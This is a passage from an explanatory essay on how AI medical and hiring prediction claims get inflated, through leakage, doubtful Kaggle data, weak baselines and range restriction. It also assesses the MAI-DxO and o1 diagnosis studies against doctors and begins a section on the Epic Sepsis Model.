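Two of the large studies fall inside the intervals but above the central estimate, so the correction may be slightly too harsh there. The autism result is 12 points below its estimated ceiling. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the model in that study had room to improve, but the correction may equally have left some inflation in place.

Accuracy may also fall in larger studies partly because the task is harder. Small studies often recruit clear-cut patients at one site, while large ones pool people from many sites and scanners. Even then, the small studies would be a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary clinics.

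### Data of doubtful origin

Some prediction models may also be built on data that don't describe real people. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two large datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share data and practise building models. They found 125 published studies of prediction models that used these datasets. Neither dataset came with information on when, where, why or how it was collected, and both failed all nine items on a checklist of data origins.

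*‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicate patients and very few missing values. Neither proves that the data were invented, since someone may have deleted incomplete records, and rounding can make two patients look identical. The preprint called the datasets "likely to be simulated or fabricated" (quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup*, 2026), but the abstract of the journal version says only that nobody could verify their authenticity.

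Internal validation cannot show whether the patients in a file exist. A model can score well on a held-out part of the file either way, and if someone generated the file from a simple rule, the model may recover that rule and score very highly. The duplicates could raise the score further.

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of these models were in clinical use, and 86 review articles cited the studies. Developers built another 11 models into phone or computer tools, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, and two stroke calculators were still online. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the papers, according to Gibson's employer, the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026).

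Wide use made the data look trustworthy. One researcher defended a paper by citing 25 others that had used the same dataset. In July, researchers justified using the stroke data in a new preprint by saying that more than 100 articles had done so, a figure they took from the work that exposed the problem. Kaggle says that such datasets are for practice and development and shouldn't serve as primary evidence for medical decisions. The stroke dataset was still online in late July, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). The dataset that Kaggle removed was a separate collection of face images, which included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that can resemble a stroke.

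Nobody yet knows how common such data are, but Gibson's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets. Retraction Watch reported another case in November in *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026). More than a dozen papers since 2023 make that claim, and they seem to rely on fingerprint images that never came with the owners' blood types.

### What an outsider can detect

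A press release can contain useful clues, but readers need the code or the data to find most of the errors developers make in preparing data.

| Error | Possible clue in a press release or sales document | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | No mention of held-out or new people | The paper's methods section, or the code |
| Filling gaps or choosing predictors on all the data | A score too high for the task | The code, read in order |
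| Duplicate records | Usually none | The data |
| Predictor that stands in for the outcome | The list of predictors, if there is one | The full list, with the time staff recorded each item |
| Training on the future | Test years that overlap with training years | The paper's account of the split, or the code |
| Unrepresentative test people | Where they came from and whom the developers excluded | A test on the buyer's own population |
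| Best of many models | The number of models tried, if given | A log of every model and test |
| Small sample | The number of people with the outcome | The paper |
| Doubtful data | The name of a public dataset | Confirmation from whoever collected the data |

An implausible score is often the only clue to a hidden error. Kapoor and Narayanan thought AUCs well above 0.9 for predicting the outbreak of civil war looked implausible, because social outcomes are so hard to forecast. Looking for implausible scores misses modest inflation and could wrongly count against a real breakthrough, so such a score is a reason to ask for the code but doesn't prove there is an error.

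Reading the papers closely wouldn't have exposed any of the four civil-war errors. Rerunning the code wouldn't have either, because faulty code reproduces the faulty result. Kapoor and Narayanan had to read the code, and one of the 12 papers came with more than 10,000 lines. They propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leakage when they publish a model. The answers would have revealed all four errors, but only if they were correct, and outsiders can't confirm that without the code and data, which are often unavailable. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a review of models for appendicitis in children, appraised ten studies in detail and found open code or data for two, both from the same research group.

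## Why the established predictor comes out too low

An AI system's lead over the established predictor also grows when the established predictor scores lower than it would in normal use, even if the AI's own test is flawless. Researchers may build the established predictor carelessly, pick an outdated version, leave out information that staff normally have, or score it on a task it wasn't designed for. In hiring, admissions and lending, they may also test it only on people it has already accepted, which makes a good predictor look weak.

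### Baselines that nobody tuned

Medical researchers usually compare machine learning with logistic regression. Plain logistic regression can miss a pattern that changes direction, as it did in the civil-war data, but a statistician can often fix this. If both very thin and very heavy patients are more likely to die after an operation, for example, a squared term for weight captures the pattern. If a study leaves that term out, part of a random forest's lead comes from the omission.

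Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both kinds of model to predict a yes-or-no outcome in patients. The studies gave them 282 pairs of AUCs, one for a regression and one for a machine-learning model. They checked each pair for five problems:

- a biased or unclear test of accuracy
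- automatic selection of predictors for only one of the two methods
- different treatment of continuous variables such as age
- different predictors for the two methods
- an adjustment for rare outcomes in only one of them

A pair with any of these problems, or with reporting too unclear to tell, counted as having a high risk of bias. Among the 145 low-risk pairs, the average difference between machine learning and regression was zero. Among the 137 high-risk pairs, machine learning led by an average of 0.34 in log(AUC/(1 − AUC)). If the regression had an AUC of 0.75, that lead would put machine learning at about 0.81.

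The average difference of zero has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale, so against a regression with an AUC of 0.75, the average machine-learning model could have an AUC anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. Single decision trees, the most common machine-learning method in the sample, did worse than the other methods and lowered the average. On the other hand, only seven of the 71 studies examined whether the regression needed nonlinear terms, and the five checks didn't cover this. Many of the low-risk pairs may therefore have used a simpler regression than a good statistician would build, and regression still matched machine learning on average.

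Weak baselines don't explain all of the 0.34 lead either. The most common problem was how the models were tested. For example, some researchers tuned a model's settings on all the data, including the data used to test it, which raises the AI's score.

Christodoulou and colleagues excluded studies that predict from images, signals or very large sets of measurements. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, describe machine learning as clearly superior for images and text. They think ordinary patient records often suit regression better, because the samples are small, the measurements are noisy, and doctors have already picked out a few predictors that matter. One study they cite suggests a random forest may need more than 20 times as many outcome events per predictor as regression does to perform stably.

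### What later reviews found

Since 2019, reviews have more often reported that machine learning performs better, but few of them make fair comparisons. A 2023 review, *Application of machine learning in predicting survival outcomes involving real-world data*, covers 17 studies that compared machine learning with Cox regression, the standard method for predicting the time until an event such as death. Machine learning did better in 15 of them. A 2025 review of 196 studies, *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer*, reports improved predictions for every type of cancer except cervical, but the studies did not consistently compare the new methods with conventional ones.

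The Cox models in such comparisons may also be untuned. Researchers who simulate patients know the true pattern in the data, so they can easily give the Cox model a fair test. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies* covers ten papers that simulated patients. Several of them simulated nonlinear effects or effects that change over time, but none of those included such effects in the Cox model.

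Other reviews average the AUCs of all the models of each type. For predicting high blood pressure, *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* (2026) cites one review with averages of 0.78 for traditional models and 0.82 for machine learning, and another with 0.75 and 0.76. The models in these averages forecast over different periods for different people. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a synthesis covering more than 18 categories of disease, gives typical AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression, 0.81 to 0.84 for random forests and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes. It warns that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of the method. In a 2024 review of heart disease, *Machine learning based prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk*, random forests averaged 0.865 and XGBoost, a popular kind of boosting,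 only 0.776. This reverses the order in the synthesis, probably because the methods were tested on different patients.

Comparisons on the same patients are more informative, though they often include too few patients. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for logistic regression and 0.885 for XGBoost among 78 patients who had surgery for bleeding around the brain. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more, so it doesn't show that the methods are equal. Machine learning can also do clearly worse. A machine-learning system estimated kidney function to within 30% of the true value for 58.9% of patients in one study cited by *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2026), a review of research on kidney disease. An existing equation adapted for Asian patients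 did so for 74.1%.

*Early detection of sepsis using machine learning algorithms* (2024) covers 73 studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and rates the evidence that machine learning beats traditional scores as "low". A small lead over a well-built regression is plausible for some tasks, but a large lead from ordinary patient records is a reason to ask how the developers built the regression.

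### Missing information and the wrong job

An AI system may beat the established method only because it has more information. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* (2024) applies the same five checks to 12 studies. Three had a high risk of bias, and in all three the regression and the machine-learning model used different predictors. The Johns Hopkins surgery system also had far more information than the checklist it beat. Doctors are at a similar disadvantage when researchers test them without the reference materials they would normally consult.

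Sometimes the comparator was not designed to make the forecast. *Gastric cancer survival prediction using artificial intelligence models* (2026) pools five studies and finds that AI outperforms conventional methods by 0.04 in AUC (range 0.02 to 0.07). In three of the five, the main comparator was TNM staging, which describes how large a tumour is and how far it has spread. Stage is closely related to survival, but it doesn't account for a patient's age and other illnesses, which also affect survival.

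Emergency doctors use the Wells criteria, a points score for suspected blood clots in the lungs, to decide who can safely go without a scan. OncLive's *The Medical AI Revolution* describes a model that combined health records, ECGs and doctors' notes from 21,183 patients and reached an AUC of 0.84, well above the Wells score in the same patients. But AUC covers every level of risk, not just the low end that matters for that decision, and ties count against a score with few possible totals. An AUC for the score alone also leaves out the blood test that doctors combined with it in the 2001 study that established the criteria. In that study, 99.5% of the patients they cleared using both had no clot.

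The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds because most low-risk patients have no clot anyway. The AI might still be better at ruling out clots, but a higher AUC doesn't show that. Showing it would require counting the clots each method misses when both clear the same number of patients.

Whether a baseline is too weak depends partly on the claim. If a hospital uses an old checklist, an AI model that beats it is an improvement for that hospital. But a newer checklist might give the hospital much of the same improvement at little cost, as the Istanbul results for AUB-HAS2 suggest.

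### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Research on simulating fluids, such as air flowing over a wing, gives the clearest measure of how much a weak baseline can matter. Conventional software already solves the equations accurately, so the main promise of machine learning is speed. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for a fair comparison. Researchers should compare speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed, and they should compare against an efficient conventional method. Without the first rule, even the same conventional program could appear many times faster just because it was set to calculate a rougher answer.

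They found 82 papers that compared the speed of the two approaches, and 76 of them claimed that machine learning was faster. Of those, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 may have done so, and 14 made a fair comparison. The papers with weak baselines tended to claim larger gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method did better in seven. In one of these, machine learning had been reported as 12 times faster but turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower. Machine learning still did better in the other three, but by less. Two reported speed-ups of about 1,000 times fell to about 7 times.

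The same study also looked at 60 papers on a machine-learning technique known to be slower than conventional methods for this task. Only 8% of them reported the speed comparison in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform conventional methods. So people who read only abstracts rarely see the comparisons in which AI does worse.

McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also judged the baselines themselves, and the papers are about speed rather than forecasting. But one cause they identify is that machine-learning researchers often lack expertise in the method they are trying to beat, and that could easily apply elsewhere. For example, a company that builds AI for hiring may know little about running a good structured interview.

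### Testing only the people who got in

Range restriction can also bias the comparison in favour of AI. If an employer or university used the established score to choose people, nearly everyone left in the data has a high score, so the score varies less and its correlation with performance falls. A new AI score played no part in the choice, so it usually keeps most of its variation.

Suppose a company gives all its applicants an established test and an AI score. Among all applicants, the test correlates 0.50 with later performance and the AI score 0.40, and the two scores are independent. Both scores and performance have a standard deviation of 1. The test accounts for 0.25 of the variance in performance (0.50 squared), the AI score for 0.16, and everything else for the remaining 0.59.

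The company hires the half of applicants who score highest on the test. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues show in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this cuts the standard deviation of test scores among those hired to 0.60. The variance the test contributes to performance falls to 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, while the other two parts stay the same. The total is now 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.59 = 0.84, so the standard deviation of performance is √0.84, or 0.917.

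Each correlation among the people hired equals the original correlation times the score's new standard deviation, divided by the new standard deviation of performance. For the test, this is 0.50 × 0.60 / 0.917 = 0.33. For the AI score, it is 0.40 × 1 / 0.917 = 0.44, so the AI now looks like the better predictor. Its correlation is higher than it was among all applicants because hiring on the test removed some of the variation in performance that the AI score couldn't explain.

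| Score | Correlation among all applicants | Standard deviation among those hired | Correlation among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established test | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| AI score, independent of the test | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| AI score, correlated 0.50 with the test | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

Replacing the test with the AI would be a mistake here. If the company hires the half of applicants who score highest on the test, its new employees perform on average 0.40 standard deviations above the average applicant. Hiring on the AI score alone would lower this to 0.32, and combining the two scores would raise it to 0.51.

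The reversal depends on how much the two scores overlap (last row of the table). In this example, it happens only if they correlate below 0.35. Sackett and colleagues found few correlations as high as 0.50 between different kinds of hiring measures, so a reversal is realistic when an AI measures something new, but much less likely when it measures nearly the same thing as the existing test. Henderson (2021) simulated hiring the top 20% of applicants and found that selection distorted three predictors by different amounts and in different directions, depending on how the employer chose. Studies of current employees generally favoured new predictors.

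The formula for the score used in selection is:

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

Here R is the correlation among all applicants, r is the correlation among those accepted, and u is the score's standard deviation among those accepted divided by its standard deviation among all applicants. Researchers who know r and u can work backwards with the version in Quantargo's *range.correction*, a help page for statistical software:

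R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

With r = 0.33 and u = 0.60, this gives back 0.50. Le and Schmidt (2006) explain that the formula is appropriate when the employer selected people solely on that score. It also assumes that performance rises linearly with the score and that forecasts are equally uncertain at every score. If performance levels off among the highest-scoring applicants, for example, the people hired come from the flat part of the curve, and the corrected figure will be too low.

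### Corrections that overshoot

A correction can also overstate how well the established method predicts. Sackett and colleagues argue that this has happened for decades in research on hiring. Researchers often don't know how much variation each study lost, so they apply the figure from the few studies that report it to all of them. Those few studies mostly followed applicants, whom the employer may have selected on the score in question. Most of the others tested current employees whom the employer had hired in some other way, so the score's standard deviation usually fell by less than 10%.

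In one European review of ability tests, only 20 of 120 studies had an estimate of how much narrower the spread of test scores was among the people tested than among job applicants, and about 78% of the studies tested current employees. Correcting all the studies for this narrower spread in the same way, and for errors in managers' performance ratings, raised the average correlation between test scores and job performance from 0.29 to 0.62. Sackett and colleagues' revised figures for most selection methods are 0.10 to 0.20 lower than the earlier ones.

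Estimating the loss of spread in scores from the acceptance rate can also overstate it. Sackett and colleagues describe 174 colleges that made offers to an average of 62% of applicants. If the colleges had chosen only on the SAT, a US admissions test, the standard deviation of scores among applicants would have been 1.54 times that among students who enrolled. The actual ratio was 1.2, because colleges also look at other things and some applicants turn down offers.

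A difference of that size can change which method appears to predict better. Suppose a study of accepted people finds correlations of 0.33 for the established score and 0.44 for an independent AI score. With a ratio of 1.54, the corrected correlations are 0.47 for the established score and 0.41 for the AI score. With a ratio of 1.2, they are 0.39 for the established score and 0.43 for the AI score.

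Other researchers dispute how far to take this criticism. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, object to leaving studies of current employees uncorrected. Sackett and colleagues answer in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that researchers should correct these studies when they have the information to do so. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* points out that correcting some predictors but not others biases the ranking.

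All three positions are compatible with measuring how much each score varies among applicants and among those accepted, then using those figures to correct that score's correlation with outcomes. A company that runs its AI on every applicant can collect both figures for the AI's score. Without them, a strong correlation between the AI's score and outcomes among the people accepted suggests that the AI picks up something the established score misses. That is a better argument for using both scores than for replacing one with the other.

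## Claims that AI diagnoses better than doctors

Researchers can fix a weak comparator by repeating the test with a stronger one, as Microsoft did with one of the best-known claims in medical AI. On 30 June 2025, the company announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved up to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori), the blog post announcing the result, described this as more than four times the doctors' rate. A preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), came out alongside the post.

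*Science* published the work on 22 October 2026, reporting that MAI-DxO reached the correct final diagnosis in 83% of cases and the doctors in 36%. The AI's score had barely changed, but the doctors could now consult reference materials. The share of correct diagnoses is a simpler measure than an AUC. MAI-DxO is a research system, unlike the risk scores that companies already sell to hospitals.

### How the benchmark works

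The cases come from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about patients whose illnesses were unusually hard to identify. Nori and colleagues turned 304 of them, published between 2017 and 2025, into an interactive test called SDBench. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils whose symptoms haven't improved with antibiotics. The doctor or AI taking the test can then ask questions and order tests before giving one final diagnosis.

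A separate AI model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases facts only on request. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work" but gives the result of a named blood test, without interpreting it. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it answered "not available" instead, which hinted that the request was on the wrong track.

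The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so its invented results could also contain hints. Doctors reviewed 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis. Given that sample size, hints could still appear in up to about 0.6% of answers. The doctors compared with the AI made about 14 requests per case on average, and at that rate hints could affect up to 8% of cases. That is too few to explain the AI's lead of more than 60 points, and those doctors used the same gatekeeper.

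A simulator can affect results in subtler ways. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, analysed a different benchmark and noted that the point at which a model stops asking questions depends on the model, the simulator's replies and the rules of the exercise. Overall scores don't separate these effects.

OpenAI's o3 model marks each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct, and means roughly that the patient's care would be the same as with the true diagnosis. In the 2025 results, the system being marked also ran on o3. Microsoft's own doctors checked 112 marks and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict, so the marking probably didn't inflate the AI's score.

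SDBench also adds up what each diagnosis would cost. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and most test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list. Without a price on tests, an AI could do well just by ordering every test.

MAI-DxO uses a single language model to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks up to three tests per round, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the system asked about hand sanitizer early and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues chose this example,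 so it doesn't show how often the panel helps.

### What the doctors could not use

The 21 doctors in the preprint practised in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked alone, typed their questions into a chat window and spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. The best of them solved 41% of cases.

Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, AI models or any other online source. This was sensible, because the doctors might have found the published cases by searching. But doctors normally look things up and ask colleagues, so the 20% score measures how well generalists diagnose from memory on cases that a leading journal picked for their difficulty. In the announcement, King and Nori listed the lack of textbooks and colleagues as a limitation, several paragraphs below the claim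 that the AI was more than four times as accurate as the doctors.

The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, whereas the AI's 85.5% covers all 304. The AI did slightly better on the newest cases than on the full set, so the mismatch doesn't favour it. The models are also least likely to have memorised the newest cases, because most of them appeared after the models' training data ended.

The announcement's main figures also come from different versions of the system. The version that solved 85.5% of cases used several panels working in parallel, and its tests and visits cost $7,184 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. The claim that MAI-DxO was cheaper than doctors comes from a version with a budget, which solved 79.9% of cases for about $2,400 each. That version was both more accurate and cheaper than the doctors, so the company could have made its point with it alone.

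Most of the lead came from o3 rather than Microsoft's system. With only a short set of instructions, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases, enough to account for about nine tenths of the 65.6-point gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors.

### What changed in the journal version

In the nearly 16 months between the announcement and the *Science* paper, Microsoft replaced o3 with OpenAI's newer GPT-5 in its main tests. *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the paper, gives the exact scores as 83.2% for MAI-DxO, 36.1% for doctors with reference books and the internet, and 22.3% for doctors without them. The 83.2% seems to come from a single panel with no budget limit, so the matching preprint figure is 81.9%, not 85.5%.

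The rows of the table go from the announcement to the journal version, changing one thing at a time. The second and third rows combine results that Microsoft didn't present as its main comparison, but they show how much each change matters.

| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement: o3, several panels, doctors without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 65.6 |
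| One panel instead of several | 81.9% | 19.9% | 4.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5 instead of o3 | 83.2% | 19.9% | 4.2 | 63.3 |
| Newer score for doctors without references | 83.2% | 22.3% | 3.7 | 60.9 |
| Doctors with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 47.1 |

The gap between the AI and the doctors shrank by 18.5 points, and giving the doctors references accounts for 13.8 points, about three quarters of the change. Dropping the parallel panels lowered the AI's score by 3.6 points, and using the newer model raised it by 1.3. The doctors' score without references rose by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance.

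The AI's score held up, but its margin over the doctors shrank. The ratio of the AI's score to the doctors' fell by almost half, while the gap between the scores fell by just over a quarter, because a ratio is very sensitive to a low score in the denominator. If the doctors in the first study had solved 16% of cases instead of 20%, Microsoft could have announced "more than five times" with the same AI. The gap is more useful to a hospital, since it is the number of extra correct diagnoses per 100 such cases.

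The true gap could be slightly larger or smaller than 47 points. Doctors with internet access might have found a published case, which would make their 36% too high. GPT-5 may have trained on more of the cases than o3 did, which would make the 83% too high.

GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the cases, so the panel added 4.3 points. It had a larger effect on cost. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the paper, GPT-5 alone cost $8,409 per case and MAI-DxO $5,430, while the doctors with references cost $4,725. Microsoft's October announcement nevertheless said the AI achieved its accuracy at half or even a third of the cost. That is true only of cheaper versions, one of which solved 80.9% for $2,241 and another 79.6% for $1,303. Because the cheaper versions lost so little accuracy, the cost claim is misleading about the headline version but right about what the system can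 do in the simulation.

### More ordinary cases

The second test in the *Science* paper used 325 patients from MIMIC-IV-ED, an emergency-department database. MAI-DxO solved 80.3% of these cases, 1.7 times the doctors' 46.8%. Compared with the journal cases, the AI did about as well and the doctors did better, as one would expect with illnesses they see more often.

For most hospitals, this is better evidence than the journal cases. It is also closer to external validation, though Microsoft ran the test itself. Antipov reports that all 15 researchers work for the company and own its shares, and that nobody had independently replicated the results by late October. Microsoft has said it will release the code and some of the cases, which would let outsiders test other models or stronger doctors.

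Microsoft's October announcement opened with the 1.7 figure and also gave the ratios for doctors with and without references. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used "more than twice as accurate", and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) mentioned the simulation in its headline. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) rounds up the 3.7 ratio for doctors without references. Four months before the *Science* paper, Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) still repeated the 2025 figures.

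### OpenAI's o1 in a Boston emergency room

The other prominent claim changed in a different way, with a more modest title and more evidence. In December 2024, Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues posted a preprint titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. When *Science* published the paper on 30 April 2026, the title was the same except that "Superhuman" had been removed. The published paper includes an emergency-room study that was not in the first preprint.

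The abstract, which Medical Brief reprinted, describes five experiments on difficult cases with hundreds of doctors as a baseline, then a comparison on randomly selected emergency patients at a large hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 matched and often outperformed both the doctors and GPT-4, an earlier model. The researchers worked at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so OpenAI wasn't running the test of its own model.

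In the emergency study, the team tested o1 on written records at three points, from triage (when staff first assess a patient) to admission. *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* (Ticong, 2026) describes a blinded comparison with two attending (fully qualified) physicians. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that in the early cases, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time, compared with about 50% to 55% for the doctors.

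These ratios, 1.2 and 1.3, are much smaller than Microsoft's. The study had 76 patients, according to ChatAI's *AI Diagnoses Patients More Accurately Than Doctors in Emergency Room Study* (2026), so o1 diagnosed about 51 correctly, the better doctor about 42 and the other about 38. The margin of error on o1's score of 67% is about 11 points either way. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because all three judged the same patients, but a lead of nine patients over one doctor is weak evidence about doctors in general.

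The small number of doctors is a common problem in these tests. In *AgentClinic*, an earlier benchmark with simulated patients, the best AI model scored 62% and three physicians averaged 54%. The physicians' average had a margin of 28.5 points either way, so the test can't show who was better.

In both *Science* papers, the AI named the right illness more often than doctors who worked from the same written information. The two teams used different models and different cases, so I think that ranking is now fairly secure when the doctors are generalists and the cases are presented as text. The differences between the papers don't show that the AI's lead disappears in realistic tests, because o1 is an older model than GPT-5, the records differed, and the o1 study counted near misses as successes.

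HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a *JAMA Network Open* study by Arya Rao and colleagues, also from Harvard Medical School. Leading models were good at the final diagnosis but worse at an earlier stage, listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis). M3 Global Research adds that they tended to settle too early on one explanation when several were possible, and that Rao's team thinks the models aren't ready to make clinical decisions alone.

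A model can name the right illness without listing the alternatives that a careful doctor should rule out, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that o1 did well early in emergency cases. Those alternatives matter if the first guess is wrong, which is why Microsoft's panel includes a role for challenging the leading diagnosis.

### The argument over replacing doctors

In September 2026, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published an article in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argue, after reviewing hundreds of studies, that AI already outperforms doctors on five basic tasks. These include getting useful information from patients, diagnosing them, and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and Khosla expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skills. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*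 (2026), a Chinese news story, summarises the article.

They also think AI alone will probably do the thinking part of medicine better than a doctor working with AI, so keeping a human involved could make care worse. Emanuel described the argument as a prediction about four years from now.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies contradicted the article's conclusions and that some were simulations rather than blinded trials, which medicine treats as its gold standard. He cited research from February in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. The association wants AI tools to be part of doctor-led care.

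Whyte's example concerns patients who used AI without a doctor, which is close to what Emanuel and Khosla propose. Evidence about chatbots can quickly go out of date, and newer models may be better at drawing information out of people. But a better score on SDBench wouldn't show that they are, because its gatekeeper answers in clinical language and, unlike a patient, doesn't forget symptoms.

Whether a doctor improves on AI depends on whether the doctor can recognise its mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 83 of 100 cases, and a doctor overrules it in 20 of them and gets seven of those right. If the doctor overrules it at random, the AI would have been right in about 17 of the 20, so about ten correct diagnoses are lost. If the 20 include all 17 of the AI's mistakes, the AI would have been right in only three, so the doctor adds four. A low score for doctors working alone doesn't show which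 case is closer to real practice. Finding out requires comparing doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI on the same patients. The 2025 Microsoft study didn't test this because it barred its doctors from using AI.

### What simulated cases leave untested

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms, because every patient in the journal cases has a real illness. False alarms matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and ten have a serious disease. An AI that finds nine of the ten but wrongly suspects serious disease in 5% of the others would raise about 59 warnings, 50 of them false. Some of those 50 people would have unnecessary scans or biopsies. This AI could get the same score on the journal cases as one that raised no false alarms.

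The simulation also skips some of a doctor's work, because someone has already examined the patient, read the scans and decided which facts belong in the file. In a clinic, a patient may leave out a symptom or misremember when it started, and a doctor may notice something that nobody asked about. Neither MAI-DxO nor the doctors in the study worked under these conditions, so the comparison is fair in one sense, but it doesn't test some of the skills on which doctors might do better.

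Neither Microsoft test included the specialists who would normally handle the hardest cases. A generalist who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, and several specialists might then discuss the case. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians and not with specialist teams. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the AI should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. That depends on where someone plans to use it. A 47-point lead over generalists could be very relevant in a remote clinic with one generalist and no specialist to call, but it is weak evidence that the AI would add anything at a teaching hospital.

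None of these studies shows that patients do better with AI diagnosis. SDBench counts the price of a test but not its risks, the wait for results or the treatment that follows. A correct diagnosis may also make no difference if the patient's doctors would have reached it a day later. o1's early lead might matter more for emergency patients, since some conditions need treatment within hours, but the researchers didn't use its answers to treat anyone. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, recommends using such models to supplement a doctor's judgment until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

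In October 2026, Beth Israel Deaconess published a study of Google's diagnostic AI, AMIE, in which 98 patients described their symptoms to it from home before a clinic visit. A doctor supervised each conversation live, and the doctor at the visit could read the transcript or a summary. The study tested whether this was feasible, so it is a step towards real care but doesn't show that AMIE diagnoses better than doctors.

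Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital, in which patients will talk to its system and researchers will compare its conclusions with those of doctors who assess the patients independently. The study could show whether the ranking holds when the information comes from patients instead of case files. The patients will still get their usual care, so the study won't show whether acting on the AI's diagnoses would make them healthier. The company hasn't given a start date.

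## Risk scores sold to hospitals

MAI-DxO is still a research system, but hospitals use commercial risk scores on patients every day. One of the best-documented is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores patients' records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off the hospital chooses.

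Epic told customers that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), the figures come from a document on an Epic website that requires institutional access, so researchers without that access could not easily examine the claim.

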